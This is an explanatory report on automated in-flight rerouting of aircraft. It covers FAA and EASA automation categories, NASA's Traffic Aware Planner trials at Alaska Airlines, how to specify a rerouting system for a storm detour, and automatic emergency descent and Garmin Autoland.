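# Aircraft that change route or altitude without a pilot's input: certification, authority and accountability

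## What the aircraft, the pilot and the controller each decide today

A rerouting system, on board the aircraft or linked to it, works out a change of route or altitude during flight and may carry it out. Airliners have carried computers that can follow a stored route for more than forty years, but people still choose the route and approve changes to it. The exceptions are mostly emergency systems, which can bring an aircraft down to a safer altitude or land it when the pilot cannot. Developers now want systems to act independently in ordinary flying too, for example to go round a thunderstorm or keep clear of other traffic. Pilots, airline ground staff and air traffic controllers currently share those decisions, under rules that give each a different role.

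### From flight plan to flown route

Before an airline flight, a flight plan sets out the waypoints (named positions) the aircraft will pass and its cruising altitude, speed and fuel. At a US airline, a dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground, prepares the plan. Dispatchers weigh weather, fuel, winds at altitude and air traffic congestion, according to *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, a July 2026 trade press survey in Military & Aerospace Electronics. US rules make the dispatcher and the pilot in command jointly responsible for planning, and the flight may not leave unless both think it can be made safely.

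The pilot in command, normally the captain, holds final legal responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight. In an emergency that needs immediate action, US rules let the pilot in command break any other flying rule as far as the emergency requires.

A flight plan is only a request, though. The airline files it with air traffic control, and a controller answers with a clearance, which authorises a stated route and altitude and may differ from the request. Controllers use clearances to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which in radar-controlled cruise is typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Under US rules, pilots may therefore deviate from a clearance only if they get an amended one, if they have an emergency, or if they are following a climb or descent instruction from the collision avoidance system.

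The crew enters the cleared route into the flight management system, a computer that stores the waypoints and calculates the path between them, as well as arrival times and fuel use. The autopilot moves the flight controls to follow that path, or to hold a heading or altitude set by a pilot. These two systems do most of the steering on an airline flight, along a route that people have chosen.

When the route changes in flight, the controller may read out the new clearance by radio or send it as text over a data link. *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, explains that a pilot can generally load a revised route into the flight management system with one button press, which avoids typing errors. Before take-off, though, pilots must enter standard departure procedures by hand because of limits in the ground systems. On several Honeywell flight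 management systems, the pilot opens the message, pages through it to view every waypoint, and then selects a prompt to apply the new route. The system holds that route as a modified or pending flight plan, and the aircraft keeps following the old plan until the crew activates the new one.

NAV CANADA (2026), which runs Canadian air traffic control, describes incidents in which pilots replied "WILCO" (will comply) to a new route clearance and then forgot to activate the route, or found only after replying that they could not fly it. Several airlines therefore have their crews load, review and execute the clearance before replying. A more automatic system could prevent crews from forgetting to activate the route, but it could also remove the review, which is when a pilot would notice that the new route runs through a storm or needs more fuel than the aircraft has.

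### Twenty minutes, five minutes, thirty-five seconds

In this example, an airliner is flying west across the United States with two pilots and 150 passengers. It is at 36,000 feet with a ground speed of 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. A line of thunderstorms lies across its route 160 nautical miles, or 20 minutes, ahead. The nearest clear air is 40 nautical miles south of the planned track.

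Going round the storm is replanning, which people usually do tens of minutes ahead. If the aircraft turns now, heads straight for the clear air and rejoins its route 160 nautical miles beyond the storm, it flies about 10 nautical miles farther, which takes 75 seconds. If the crew waits until the storm is 40 nautical miles away, the detour adds about 21 nautical miles and starts with a 45-degree turn instead of a 14-degree one. These estimates ignore the width of the turns and the depth of the storm, so the real figures would be somewhat worse. At the current range, the crew has time to check fuel, ask the dispatcher and request a clearance.

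If a second aircraft is at the same altitude and speed, on a track that crosses the first at 60 degrees, and both are due at the crossing point at the same moment, the gap between them closes at 8 nautical miles a minute. At 40 nautical miles apart they are five minutes from collision, but they will break the 5-mile separation minimum about 37 seconds before that. The controller therefore has a little under four and a half minutes to spot the conflict, choose a remedy, tell a crew and see the aircraft respond. To maintain separation, the controller usually tells one of the crews to turn or change altitude. The controller is well placed to choose the remedy because the radar shows all the nearby traffic and the controller knows what each crew is cleared to do next.

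If that fails, the remaining protection is TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and, at this altitude, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, roughly 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach. In the example, the aircraft would then be about 4.7 nautical miles apart. Pilots follow the advisory without asking the controller first, normally by hand, though on some Airbus types the autopilot can fly it for them.

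These tasks are separate because communication takes time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guidelines for Design Approval of Aircraft Data Link Communication Systems* (2016) list performance specifications for exchanges between controllers and pilots with transaction times of 130, 240 and 400 seconds. The example aircraft covers roughly 17, 32 and 53 nautical miles in those times. Even a 400-second exchange would leave more than 13 minutes before the storm. A 240-second exchange would use up nearly all the time the controller has to keep the two crossing aircraft apart, and all three are too slow for collision avoidance.

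The tasks still affect one another. A detour to the south that avoids the weather may put the airliner on a crossing track with another aircraft, and the crew may have no way to know. A system that only rerouted around storms, with 20 minutes' notice, would still create separation problems for a controller.

### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) advises against the term "autonomous aircraft" and treats tasks, rather than aircraft, as automated. Regulators can set a reliability requirement for a specific task, such as holding an altitude, but not for "autonomy" in general. A large task such as navigating may need to be split into smaller ones before anyone can specify what the equipment must do and what the pilot must know.

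For each task the FAA proposes one of four categories:

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot perform the task but cannot perform it alone.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over. The pilot must still be able to do the task.
- **Alternative** automation performs the task without supervision while it is operating. It may not work in all conditions, and where it does not, the pilot does the task.
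- **Autonomous** automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of performing it. It therefore has to respond properly in every possible operating condition.

In the storm example, following the new track on autopilot is supervised automation. Displaying the storm on the weather radar and calculating the fuel for a proposed detour are assistive, because they help the pilot choose. The pilot chooses the detour, and the controller agrees to it. An aircraft could therefore have a very sophisticated autopilot and still have almost no automation for choosing a detour.

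The FAA also treats the category as a significant factor in how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. The framework splits responsibility in a similar way. The manufacturer must build systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot must conduct each flight safely with those systems in the conditions encountered. Airlines have further duties to support the pilot. If part of the system is on the ground, as it might be with a rerouting service linked to the aircraft, the FAA wants one integrator to take responsibility for the whole system.

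The FAA worries about unexpected situations in the upper categories. Pilots handle events that neither the designer nor the airline foresaw, but doing so becomes difficult or impossible once a task is autonomous. A storm that grows across the detour after the aircraft has turned would be a fairly mild example.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) built a different scale for a narrower purpose. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA sorts systems mainly by authority, meaning the ability to make a decision without someone else's approval. The paper covers Levels 1 and 2 in detail and sketches Level 3. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without dealing directly with a user or contributing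 to a decision.

| EASA level | What the system does | Authority left to the human user | Nearest FAA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Not graded | None |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Assistive |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Assistive |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | Supervised |
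| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them; the user can intervene in every action | Partial | Supervised |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited | Alternative or autonomous |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Autonomous |

The last column gives the closest match between the two sets of definitions, and it is unofficial. Level 3A has two entries because EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and can end one drone's flight after an alert. An operator who can only end a flight has much less control than one who can also fly the drone, and the FAA would want to know which kind of operator this is.

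EASA considers accountability unchanged for Levels 1 and 2. It expects Level 3 to require rethinking accountability, because authority has moved to the system. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, covers Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent.

Pilots' representatives object to giving AI authority even below Level 3. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position appears to rule out Level 2B, where the user's authority is already partial, but would probably allow a system that proposes a detour and waits for a human to approve it.

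### Automatic landing on both scales

Automatic landing is a good test because airlines have used it since the 1960s. Usually the autopilot follows radio beams to the runway and lands the aircraft while the pilots watch, ready to abandon the landing and climb away.

On the FAA's scale this is supervised automation, which requires that the pilot be able to perform the task. Thick fog complicates the classification because the pilots may not see the runway soon enough to land by hand, so they can reject the landing but cannot take it over. The requirement is met if the task is defined as finishing the approach safely, by landing or by climbing away, but not if it is defined as landing in that fog. This is why the FAA insists on naming the task first.

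EASA's scale assigns no level to an automatic landing guided by radio beams, because Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine learning. If a camera and a trained neural network replaced the radio beams, the same landing would be Level 2A, even though the division of work in the cockpit would not change. EASA uses automatic landing to illustrate that level, and in its example the pilot can climb away even when the system has selected a landing.

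The FAA and EASA also disagree on method. The FAA recommends breaking large tasks into smaller ones. EASA tells applicants not to divide a system too finely, because a minor function that nobody was meant to supervise can then put the system in a higher level. EASA also gives the whole system one fixed level, the highest it reaches. It notes that a level on an automation scale, by contrast, can change with the phase of flight or after a fault.

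The difference between the two agencies' definitions matters little for landing, where both assume an attentive pilot, but a good deal for rerouting. Suppose the example aircraft turned south on its own and was approved to do so unmonitored, while the pilots could still step in and choose a route themselves. Under the FAA's definition, this would be alternative automation, because nobody has to monitor it. It would also fit EASA's definition of Level 2B, which requires only that the pilot be *able* to monitor and intervene, but not EASA's description of Level 2 as operating under the user's full oversight. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the applicant would probably end up at 3A. The FAA's categories distinguish more clearly between pilots who must monitor the system and pilots who may look away, whose jobs are very different.

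### What is in service

Route advice from software is already routine on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that AI tools help dispatchers compare routes before departure and find alternatives when forecasts, delays or airspace restrictions change during the flight. None of these tools flies the aircraft. NASA has also finished field tests of digital routing tools with Boeing, United Airlines and the FAA, according to AirPro News' *NASA Tests Runway Safety and Flight Routing Tech With FAA* (2026). AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (October 2026) describes the first AI agents on Jeppesen ForeFlight's airline platform, which handle crew schedules and disruptions instead of routes. These agents also only make recommendations, and staff decide what to do.

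Autopilots follow the routes that crews enter. An experimental system from the start-up Merlin Labs went further, using a language model to interpret a controller's instructions. A reporter for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* flew in a Cessna Caravan fitted with the system, which answered a mock controller in a synthetic voice and evidently identified the turn the controller wanted. The aircraft began turning after the test pilot said "Authorize".

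Some aircraft have systems that act without the pilot in an emergency. Some can descend automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, and Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport and land a small aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. The FAA approved Autoland for another type, the Epic E1000 AX turboprop, on 30 September 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*).

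No certified airliner system appears to make routine route changes without the crew accepting them. The evidence is indirect. Under data link procedures, a pilot has to act before a new clearance changes the active route, and the AI routing tools in the news only give advice. A manufacturer could have certified a narrow function of this kind with little publicity, so this evidence doesn't rule one out.

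## Specifying what the system may change

Before anyone can test or approve a rerouting system, its designers have to write down what it may do. The specification needs six parts: the inputs the system uses, the changes it may make, the constraints every new route must meet, the objective for choosing between routes that meet them, the operational domain (the conditions in which the system is approved to operate), and its behaviour outside that domain.

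### A storm 80 miles ahead

The example flight used from here on has less time to spare than the westbound one. An airliner with two pilots on board is heading east at flight level 350 (about 35,000 feet) and a ground speed of 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. A line of thunderstorms crosses its route 80 nautical miles ahead, so the airliner will reach it in 10 minutes 40 seconds. The line extends 8 miles south of the planned track and much farther north. The storm tops are at 32,000 feet.

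On its present course the aircraft would pass 3,000 feet above the tops. Suppose the designers want at least 5,000 feet, or else 20 miles to the side, which is the distance FAA guidance has long recommended for severe thunderstorms. Their first draft might look like this:

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Position, speed, fuel and active route from the aircraft; nearby traffic; forecast winds; airspace restrictions; ground radar images with a time stamp less than 5 minutes old |
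| Permitted changes | Headings up to 30 degrees either side of the planned track, rejoining within 200 miles; one climb or descent of up to 2,000 feet; no change of destination |
| Constraints | 5 miles or 1,000 feet from other aircraft; clear of terrain and closed airspace; required fuel reserve on landing |
| Objective | Lowest total of extra fuel, in gallons, plus 1 for each mile by which the route passes closer than 20 miles to a storm, unless it is 5,000 feet above the tops |
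| Operational domain | Cruise in US radar-controlled airspace, with two pilots on board and all inputs available |
| Outside the domain | Make no change, keep to the active route and alert the crew |

The draft has errors in its treatment of radar images and in its objective. Its rule for behaviour outside the domain also needs work.

### From prediction to a new route

NASA calls this kind of planning flight path management. In *An Experimental System for Strategic Flight Path Management in Advanced Air Mobility*, Karr, Sturdy and colleagues distinguish strategic planning, which keeps the flight's objectives, from tactical planning, which suspends them for something more important, such as safety. A detour that still gets the passengers to their destination is strategic. Karr and colleagues want the resulting path to be feasible for the aircraft and within the airspace rules, deconflicted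 from traffic and weather, harmonized with other airspace users, flexible enough for later changes, and optimal for the operator's business.

Replanning starts with a prediction of the aircraft's position, altitude and timing for the rest of the flight. The software needs the active route, the winds and a model of how the aircraft climbs, cruises and burns fuel. Good models can be hard to get. In *Initial Implementation and Operational Use of TASAR in Alaska Airlines Flight Operations*, Wing, Burke and colleagues describe preparing a NASA planner for Boeing 737s without Boeing's performance data, partly because the agreement to use the data came too late. The European dataset they chose instead lacked the economy cruise speeds that the 737's flight computer uses, so the team derived a table of them from an airline simulator.

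The software then compares the predicted path with the storm's forecast position, the expected tracks of other aircraft, terrain, closed airspace and the fuel on board. In the example, the only conflict it finds is with the storm.

Next, the system generates alternatives. The Autonomous Operations Planner, the NASA prototype that Karr and colleagues describe, looks for changes to lateral path, altitude or speed, and for combined changes to lateral path and altitude. It rejects any that would create a new conflict with other traffic. The draft specification doesn't permit speed changes, so the candidates for the example flight are a climb and a turn to the south.

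The software ranks the remaining alternatives. NASA's prototype can rank them by lowest energy use, shortest distance or shortest time, depending on the operator's preference. The chosen route must then be coordinated with everyone else using the airspace, which for an airliner means getting a controller's approval. Once the aircraft is flying the new route, the software resumes predicting and checking, and a change in the weather or in another aircraft's plans can start the process again.

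In October 2023 NASA tested the prototype aboard a Sikorsky research aircraft in Connecticut. A second aircraft flew conflicting flight plans, computers added virtual traffic, and the team changed the required arrival times. Both aircraft had pilots. In flight, the team completed 34 of the 52 test points it had prepared, and Karr and colleagues report adequate planning in almost all cases. These results are good evidence that the method can work, but the tests included only one real aircraft to avoid, and the prototype lacks the software assurance that unsupervised use would require. The project also did not cover flexibility, which the example flight would need if the storm grew across the detour.

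*Dynamic Path Planning Automation Architecture for Advanced Air Mobility* (Sharma, 2025) turns similar ideas into a detailed design for new types of aircraft on local and regional flights. Separate subsystems create, monitor, evaluate, revise and coordinate the path, while others handle contingencies and check the system's own health. Pilots can report something they see from the cockpit, such as a cloud building where the radar shows nothing. The planner is separate from the system that flies the path, so the same planner could advise a pilot or steer the aircraft, depending on whether a person has to accept the route before the aircraft flies it.

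### Climbing over or going round

A climb from flight level 350 to 370 would put the aircraft 5,000 feet above the storm tops and take 2 minutes at 1,000 feet a minute. Eastbound aircraft at these heights normally use odd-numbered levels (350, 370) and westbound aircraft use even ones, so the climb crosses level 360, which oncoming traffic uses.

While the aircraft climbs from level 350 to 370, it is less than 1,000 feet vertically from any traffic at 360, so only horizontal distance can keep them separated. If both fly head-on at 450 knots, they close at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climb takes 2 minutes, during which they close 30 miles. They must still be 5 miles apart at the end, so the oncoming aircraft must be at least 35 miles away when the climb begins. At 500 feet a minute, which may be all a heavy aircraft can manage near its ceiling, the climb takes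 4 minutes and the required distance rises to 65 miles. The prediction therefore has to use the climb rate the aircraft can achieve on the day.

To go round the storm, the aircraft turns about 21 degrees right, passes a point 30 miles south of its planned track and rejoins the route 80 miles beyond the storm. It stays just over 20 miles from the end of the storm line. The detour adds about 11 miles, or 87 seconds, if the storm is a thin line and the turns take up no room. The aircraft stays at level 350, where other traffic is also broadly eastbound. It would close at only about 160 knots with an aircraft some way to the south flying parallel to the original track at the same speed, which would leave far more time to resolve a conflict.

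The aircraft has less time to start the detour than the climb, though. With headings limited to 30 degrees from the track, it must turn before it is 54 miles from the storm, which gives it about three and a half minutes. A 240-second data link exchange with the controller, one of the times in the FAA's guidelines, would be too slow. The aircraft has 6 minutes to start the climb if it is to be level at 370 before it comes within 20 miles of the storm.

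The climb uses less fuel than the detour. *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept* (Underwood and Ballard, 2021) reports that Alaska Airlines' Boeing 737-900ERs burned an average of 912 gallons an hour. At that rate, the detour burns about 22 gallons. Lifting a 70-tonne aircraft by 2,000 feet takes very roughly 10 gallons, and the aircraft recovers some of that on the descent.

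However, the climb leaves no margin. If the storm tops rose by 500 feet a minute, which a growing thunderstorm can do, they would reach the aircraft's new level at about the time it arrived. The storm would have to spread south at more than 100 knots to use up the detour's margin. If traffic allows, the detour is the better choice here.

### The Traffic Aware Planner at Alaska Airlines

NASA and Alaska Airlines have already tried software that does much of this planning in ordinary passenger service, although it only advises the pilots. The Traffic Aware Planner (TAP) takes the route and the aircraft's state from onboard systems, traffic positions from a receiver, and winds and other weather from the internet. It searches for changes of route or altitude that would save fuel or time and avoid traffic, bad weather and closed airspace. A tablet in the cockpit shows the options with their predicted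 savings. If the pilots like one, they check it against the aircraft's certified systems and request it from the controller by voice, as usual.

Pilots can also use TAP to test a route change that someone else proposes. For example, a controller may offer a shortcut to a point farther along the route. If the winds are unfavourable, the shorter path can cost more to fly, and the crew may prefer to decline it.

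TAP first ran on an Alaska Airlines passenger flight in September 2017, according to Wing and colleagues. At that stage it recorded its proposals without showing them to the pilots. *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation* (Henderson, Wing and Ballard, 2019) reports that the main evaluation ran from 24 July 2018 to 30 April 2019 on three 737-900ERs. It covered 119 flights, according to Defence Industries' *NASA Langley Technology Selected as R&D 100 Winner*.

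To estimate the savings, the researchers paired flights on which crews made requests prompted by TAP with similar flights on which TAP ran unseen by the crew. They compared how far each flight's costs differed from those in its flight plan, which was meant to exclude savings crews would have found anyway. Underwood and Ballard report mean savings of 29 gallons on flights of two to four hours and 57 gallons on longer ones. The most common result was a saving close to zero, so a few good opportunities accounted for much of the benefit.

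Savings were more than twice as large, at 68 and 131 gallons, when an Alaska technical pilot used TAP from one of the front seats. This happened on only 24% of the evaluated flights. On the rest, someone in the jump seat (an extra cockpit seat) operated it and passed suggestions to the crew. Underwood and Ballard think regular use might therefore save more than the trial average. But technical pilots are specialists, and an ordinary crew may not match them.

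The annual estimates are less certain still. Underwood and Ballard's projected savings for Alaska Airlines work out at about 26,000 gallons per aircraft a year. An earlier simulation, *Annualized TASAR Benefit Estimate for Alaska Airlines Operations*, put the figure at 8,000 to 12,000. The later projection assumes that the trial's savings would carry over to other routes of similar length. It also does not account for many crews requesting the same favourable altitude if every aircraft had TAP.

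Underwood and Ballard write that controllers "usually" approve such requests, but this is part of their description of the concept, not a count from the trial. NASA expected TAP's requests to be more likely than most to be approved because the software checks for traffic and closed airspace first. A count of approvals and refusals would test that directly. The reasons for refusals would also help, since each might point to a constraint missing from the software.

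### Rerouting before departure

NASA's more recent routing trials with the FAA and airlines test a tool for rerouting flights before departure. NASA has now passed the tool to the FAA, and airlines are continuing to test it. The trade press has reported these trials alongside separate projects. NASA describes those as runway and taxiing tests with Boeing, and a 2025 trial in which a United Airlines 737 shared frequent updates of its predicted path with the airline and air traffic control.

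The tool looks for flights that could leave sooner, or delay others less, by taking a different departure route. It sends a proposal to the airline, which decides whether to use it and then coordinates digitally with air traffic control. In four years of live use around Dallas and Houston, each rerouted flight saved nearly an hour of total delay across all flights in the area, according to NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*. At Houston, the tool identified 3,870 candidate reroutes in the 2025 fiscal year, and the airline approval rate was 62%.

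That figure measures whether airlines wanted the reroutes, so it can't fill the gap in the TAP results, but it is useful to anyone writing an objective. The tool's predictions were good (it got the departure runway right more than 90% of the time), yet airlines turned down more than a third of its proposals. Some dispatchers may have been too busy to respond properly. Others probably had information the software lacked, such as a tight connection or a crew close to its duty limit. Airlines could refuse these proposals before departure and keep the original route, but a system that acted on its own in flight would have carried out the unwanted changes too.

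Planning tools on the ground and on the aircraft could also work against each other. Alaska Airlines dispatchers use Flyways, which suggests routes and leaves the decision to them, according to WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, is building a system called SMART for the FAA to predict congestion nationwide. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA has started to use SMART in a limited way around Washington, with staff reviewing its suggestions. If SMART's users moved 20 flights away from a crowded area and each aircraft's own planner then found a cheaper route back through it, the congestion would return. The specification should require the onboard planner to treat such a reroute as a constraint, even when nothing on board shows the reason for it.

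### Radar data older than its time stamp

The draft accepts ground radar images with a time stamp less than 5 minutes old, but the stamp normally gives the time when a provider combined scans from many radar stations into one image. Each scan takes several minutes, and processing and transmission add more delay. In a 2012 safety alert, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned pilots that, in extreme cases, the oldest data in such an image can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the cockpit display indicates.

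An image stamped 4 minutes ago would pass the draft's test but could contain data 24 minutes old. If the storm is moving south at 30 knots, the 20 minutes the stamp leaves out would put it 10 miles closer to the detour than the software calculates, which is half the intended margin. The error is worse for the climb, because storm tops rising at 500 feet a minute would gain 10,000 feet in those 20 minutes.

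Data can arrive regularly and still be out of date. Before the Alaska trial, Wing and colleagues measured how often TAP received its inputs. The aircraft's latitude arrived about five times a second, and the complete active route arrived every 16 seconds on average, with a longest gap of 60 seconds. These tests measured the time between deliveries, not the age of the data delivered. A new radar image could arrive every 5 minutes and still contain old scans.

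A better specification would limit the age of the oldest scan used for the relevant part of the storm. If the provider can't supply that age, the software should treat the data as 20 minutes older than its time stamp indicates and widen the margin accordingly. The specification could also require confirmation from the aircraft's own weather radar, which is current, although heavy rain can hide other weather behind it.

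The acceptable age of the data also depends on what the system does with it. The NASA team accepted the 16-second average for route data because routes rarely change during a flight. Even a longer gap would probably do little harm in a tool that only gives advice, as TAP did. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in 60 seconds. In that time, a rerouting system that could act by itself might start a turn based on a route the crew had just replaced.

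The specification should name the source of each input and how much error is acceptable, as well as the quantity itself. A wiring omission on the Alaska aircraft left TAP unconnected to the air data computer, which measures speed and altitude from air pressure. The team took some values from the flight management computer instead and calculated others, and the Mach number and climb rate were noisier than in earlier trials.

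### A margin that fuel can buy

The draft's objective adds extra fuel to a penalty for passing too close to the storm:

cost = extra fuel in gallons + *w* × miles inside the 20-mile margin

The draft sets the weight *w* at 1. The full detour, 30 miles south of the track, uses about 22 gallons and incurs no penalty, so its total is 22. A narrower detour, 20 miles south of the track, uses 10 gallons but passes 11.6 miles from the storm. That is 8.4 miles inside the margin, so its total is 18.4. The software picks the narrower detour, giving up more than 8 miles of storm margin to save 12 gallons of fuel.

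With this formula, the software chooses the wider route only if *w* is more than about 1.4. The designers could raise *w* to 10, and the software would choose correctly in this example. But the balance between the routes would shift again with a longer storm line, an aircraft that burns more fuel or an objective that also counted the cost of late passengers. Testers could easily miss the problem because the software would be doing what the formula required.

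It is safer to make the storm margin a constraint and compare fuel burn only among routes that meet it. But if the storm has closed every gap, the software will have no route to offer when the crew most needs help. Karr and colleagues explain that NASA's prototype planner deals with this by relaxing some constraints to satisfy others of higher priority.

The specification has to set that order in advance. For the example flight, the software should relax the arrival time first, then the 200-mile limit on rejoining the route, then the 30-degree limit on headings. It should never relax separation or terrain clearance to save a storm margin. If every route it finds is inside that margin, it could show the crew the least bad one, labelled as such, and leave the choice to them.

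### Outside the operational domain

Some limits of the domain are easy to see. TAP's navigation database covered only the contiguous United States, so Alaska Airlines' flights to Hawaii or Mexico were partly outside it. Other limits are harder to spot because they are in the code. When NASA adapted its planning software for aircraft that take off vertically, Karr and colleagues found that parts of it relied on the assumption that an aircraft always flies faster than the wind, which is safe for a cruising airliner but wrong for a hovering aircraft. Developers need to record such assumptions as part of the domain, or a later user may use the software where it doesn't work.

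The domain also changes during a flight as the system gains and loses inputs. For part of the Alaska trial, TAP had no internet connection in the air, so if pilots started it after take-off, it received no wind data and calculated no reroutes. That was a sensible response for an advisory tool meant to find fuel savings.

If any input is missing, the draft requires the system to stay on the active route without changes and alert the crew. In the example, that route passes over the storm with too little margin. Making no change is safe only if the crew notices the alert and has time to plan a detour, and here they have three and a half minutes. The alert should therefore show which input has failed and how long each option remains open.

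The right response also depends on which input is missing. Without current winds, the software can still find a route round the storm, but its fuel and arrival estimates will be less accurate, so it could continue with a larger fuel reserve. If the software has no traffic data, it can't determine whether a turn or climb is safe, so it should stop proposing either as conflict-free.

If the traffic data fails 3 minutes into the detour, "keep to the active route" should mean the new route, which the controller has approved. Turning back to the old one would be a further change, made without approval, and would take the aircraft towards the storm.

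## Choosing when the machine may act without the pilot

Even a detour that meets every constraint in the specification needs someone, or something, to decide that the aircraft will fly it. Designers can give a rerouting system anything from no authority over that decision to complete authority:

| Authority | If the pilot does nothing | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The aircraft keeps its route | NASA's planner at Alaska Airlines |
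| Act after consent | The aircraft keeps its route | A data link route that waits for the crew to activate it |
| Act unless vetoed within a set time | The aircraft manoeuvres when the time runs out | The Airbus A350's automatic emergency descent |
| Act and allow override | The aircraft manoeuvres at once | An autopilot that flies a resolution advisory |
| Act with no override | The aircraft manoeuvres at once, and the pilot cannot stop it | Computer control of an engine's fuel flow |

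Whether an aircraft should act without the pilot depends on how much time there is, what information the pilot has that the system lacks, and whether a wrong action would do more harm than a late one.

### Minutes for a storm, seconds for a loss of pressure

In the example flight, the airliner at 35,000 feet must turn within about three and a half minutes to go round the storm, or start climbing within six minutes to go over it. Two pilots can read a proposal, check it and call the controller in that time. They may also have information that the software lacks, such as a new weather radar return or a passenger's illness. If they answer too late for the detour, they may still be able to climb. If the system wrongly turned the aircraft by itself, it could put it in the path of traffic that the controller had no time to move.

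A loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves pilots little time to act. FAA training guidance gives a person without oxygen 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness at that altitude, and a rapid decompression can halve that. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) gives 15 seconds or less, depending on the altitude. Pilots who put their masks on at once can keep working, but those who don't may pass out before they can consent to any action by the aircraft.

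A rough formula shows how the two cases differ. Asking for consent is the better choice if

*p* × *c* × *W* > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the system's proposed action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the pilot would catch the mistake, *W* is the cost of the wrong action, *q* is the chance that the pilot doesn't answer in time, and *L* is the cost of acting late.

Suppose that for the storm *p* is 2%, *c* is 50% and *q* is 1%. Waiting for consent is then better whenever a wrong turn would do more harm than a late one, which is probably true here. For the decompression, suppose that *p* is 5%, *c* is 50% and *q* is 20%. A needless descent would have to be more than eight times as harmful as a late one to justify waiting for consent. A needless descent wastes fuel and endangers aircraft below, but a late one could kill everyone on board. These percentages are illustrations, and the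 hardest to estimate is *c*, because it depends on how closely the pilot is watching.

### Automatic emergency descents

In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca, in Cyprus, without pressurising. The crew did not recognise the problem and lost consciousness. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until the fuel ran out and it crashed near Athens with 121 people on board. Four years later, FlightGlobal reported that Airbus was considering an automatic descent for the A350, which would start only if the pilots failed to respond to an alert.

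Business jets got an automatic descent mode first. Regulators have approved Dassault's since 2013, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. It works on several Falcon models when the autopilot is on, the aircraft is above 30,000 feet and the cabin pressure has dropped to the level found at 9,700 feet or higher. The aircraft turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where it holds 250 knots until someone disengages the autopilot. The paper mentions no countdown. IFATCA took these figures from an online forum and a Honeywell web page, so they are weaker evidence than a flight manual.

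When cabin pressure falls below a set limit, the A350 alerts the crew, and if nobody reacts within 15 seconds, the autopilot starts a descent, according to Airbus (2018). The crew can also start the descent by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes. IFATCA gives the target altitude as 10,000 feet, or higher where terrain requires it. On the way down, the aircraft moves about 3 nautical miles to the right of the planned route if the autopilot was following it, or keeps its heading if the autopilot was holding one.

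The 15-second delay has little downside, since the example aircraft would fly less than 2 miles in that time. A conscious crew could stop a false alarm before the aircraft left its altitude. An unconscious crew would not need to do anything, which is the main advantage of a veto over consent when the emergency may also have disabled the pilots.

The designers still have to decide what counts as a reaction. Before the Helios pilots passed out, they were talking to the airline's engineers about a warning they had misunderstood. They were active but not dealing with the cabin pressure. A system that took any button press as proof of a capable crew could wait too long to act in a case like that.

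The Dassault and Airbus systems need little information because descending is nearly always the right response to lost pressure, but they don't plan the rest of the flight. Descending at 6,000 feet a minute, the example aircraft would reach 10,000 feet in a little over 4 minutes, after covering about 30 miles. The storm would then be roughly 50 miles ahead, with its tops 22,000 feet above the aircraft. If the pilots had not recovered by then, something else would have to choose a route around the storm and a place to land.

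### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland does make those choices. It is for small aircraft and business jets, many of which carry only one pilot. Regulators first certified it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, including nearly 250 retrofits, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three situations in which it can also start automatically: a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level for some time, and a long period without any input from the pilot. After a pressure loss, a separate emergency descent mode acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. If nobody has cancelled the descent by then, Autoland takes over. Aircraft manufacturers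 can change the turn, the altitude and other settings.

Before taking control, Autoland gives people on board time to cancel. The Civil Aviation Authority puts this at up to 10 seconds after a button press and 2 minutes after an automatic trigger, depending on the aircraft. The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The system sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and transmits a mayday call on the pilot's last frequency.
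2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles or the aircraft's remaining range, whichever is less.
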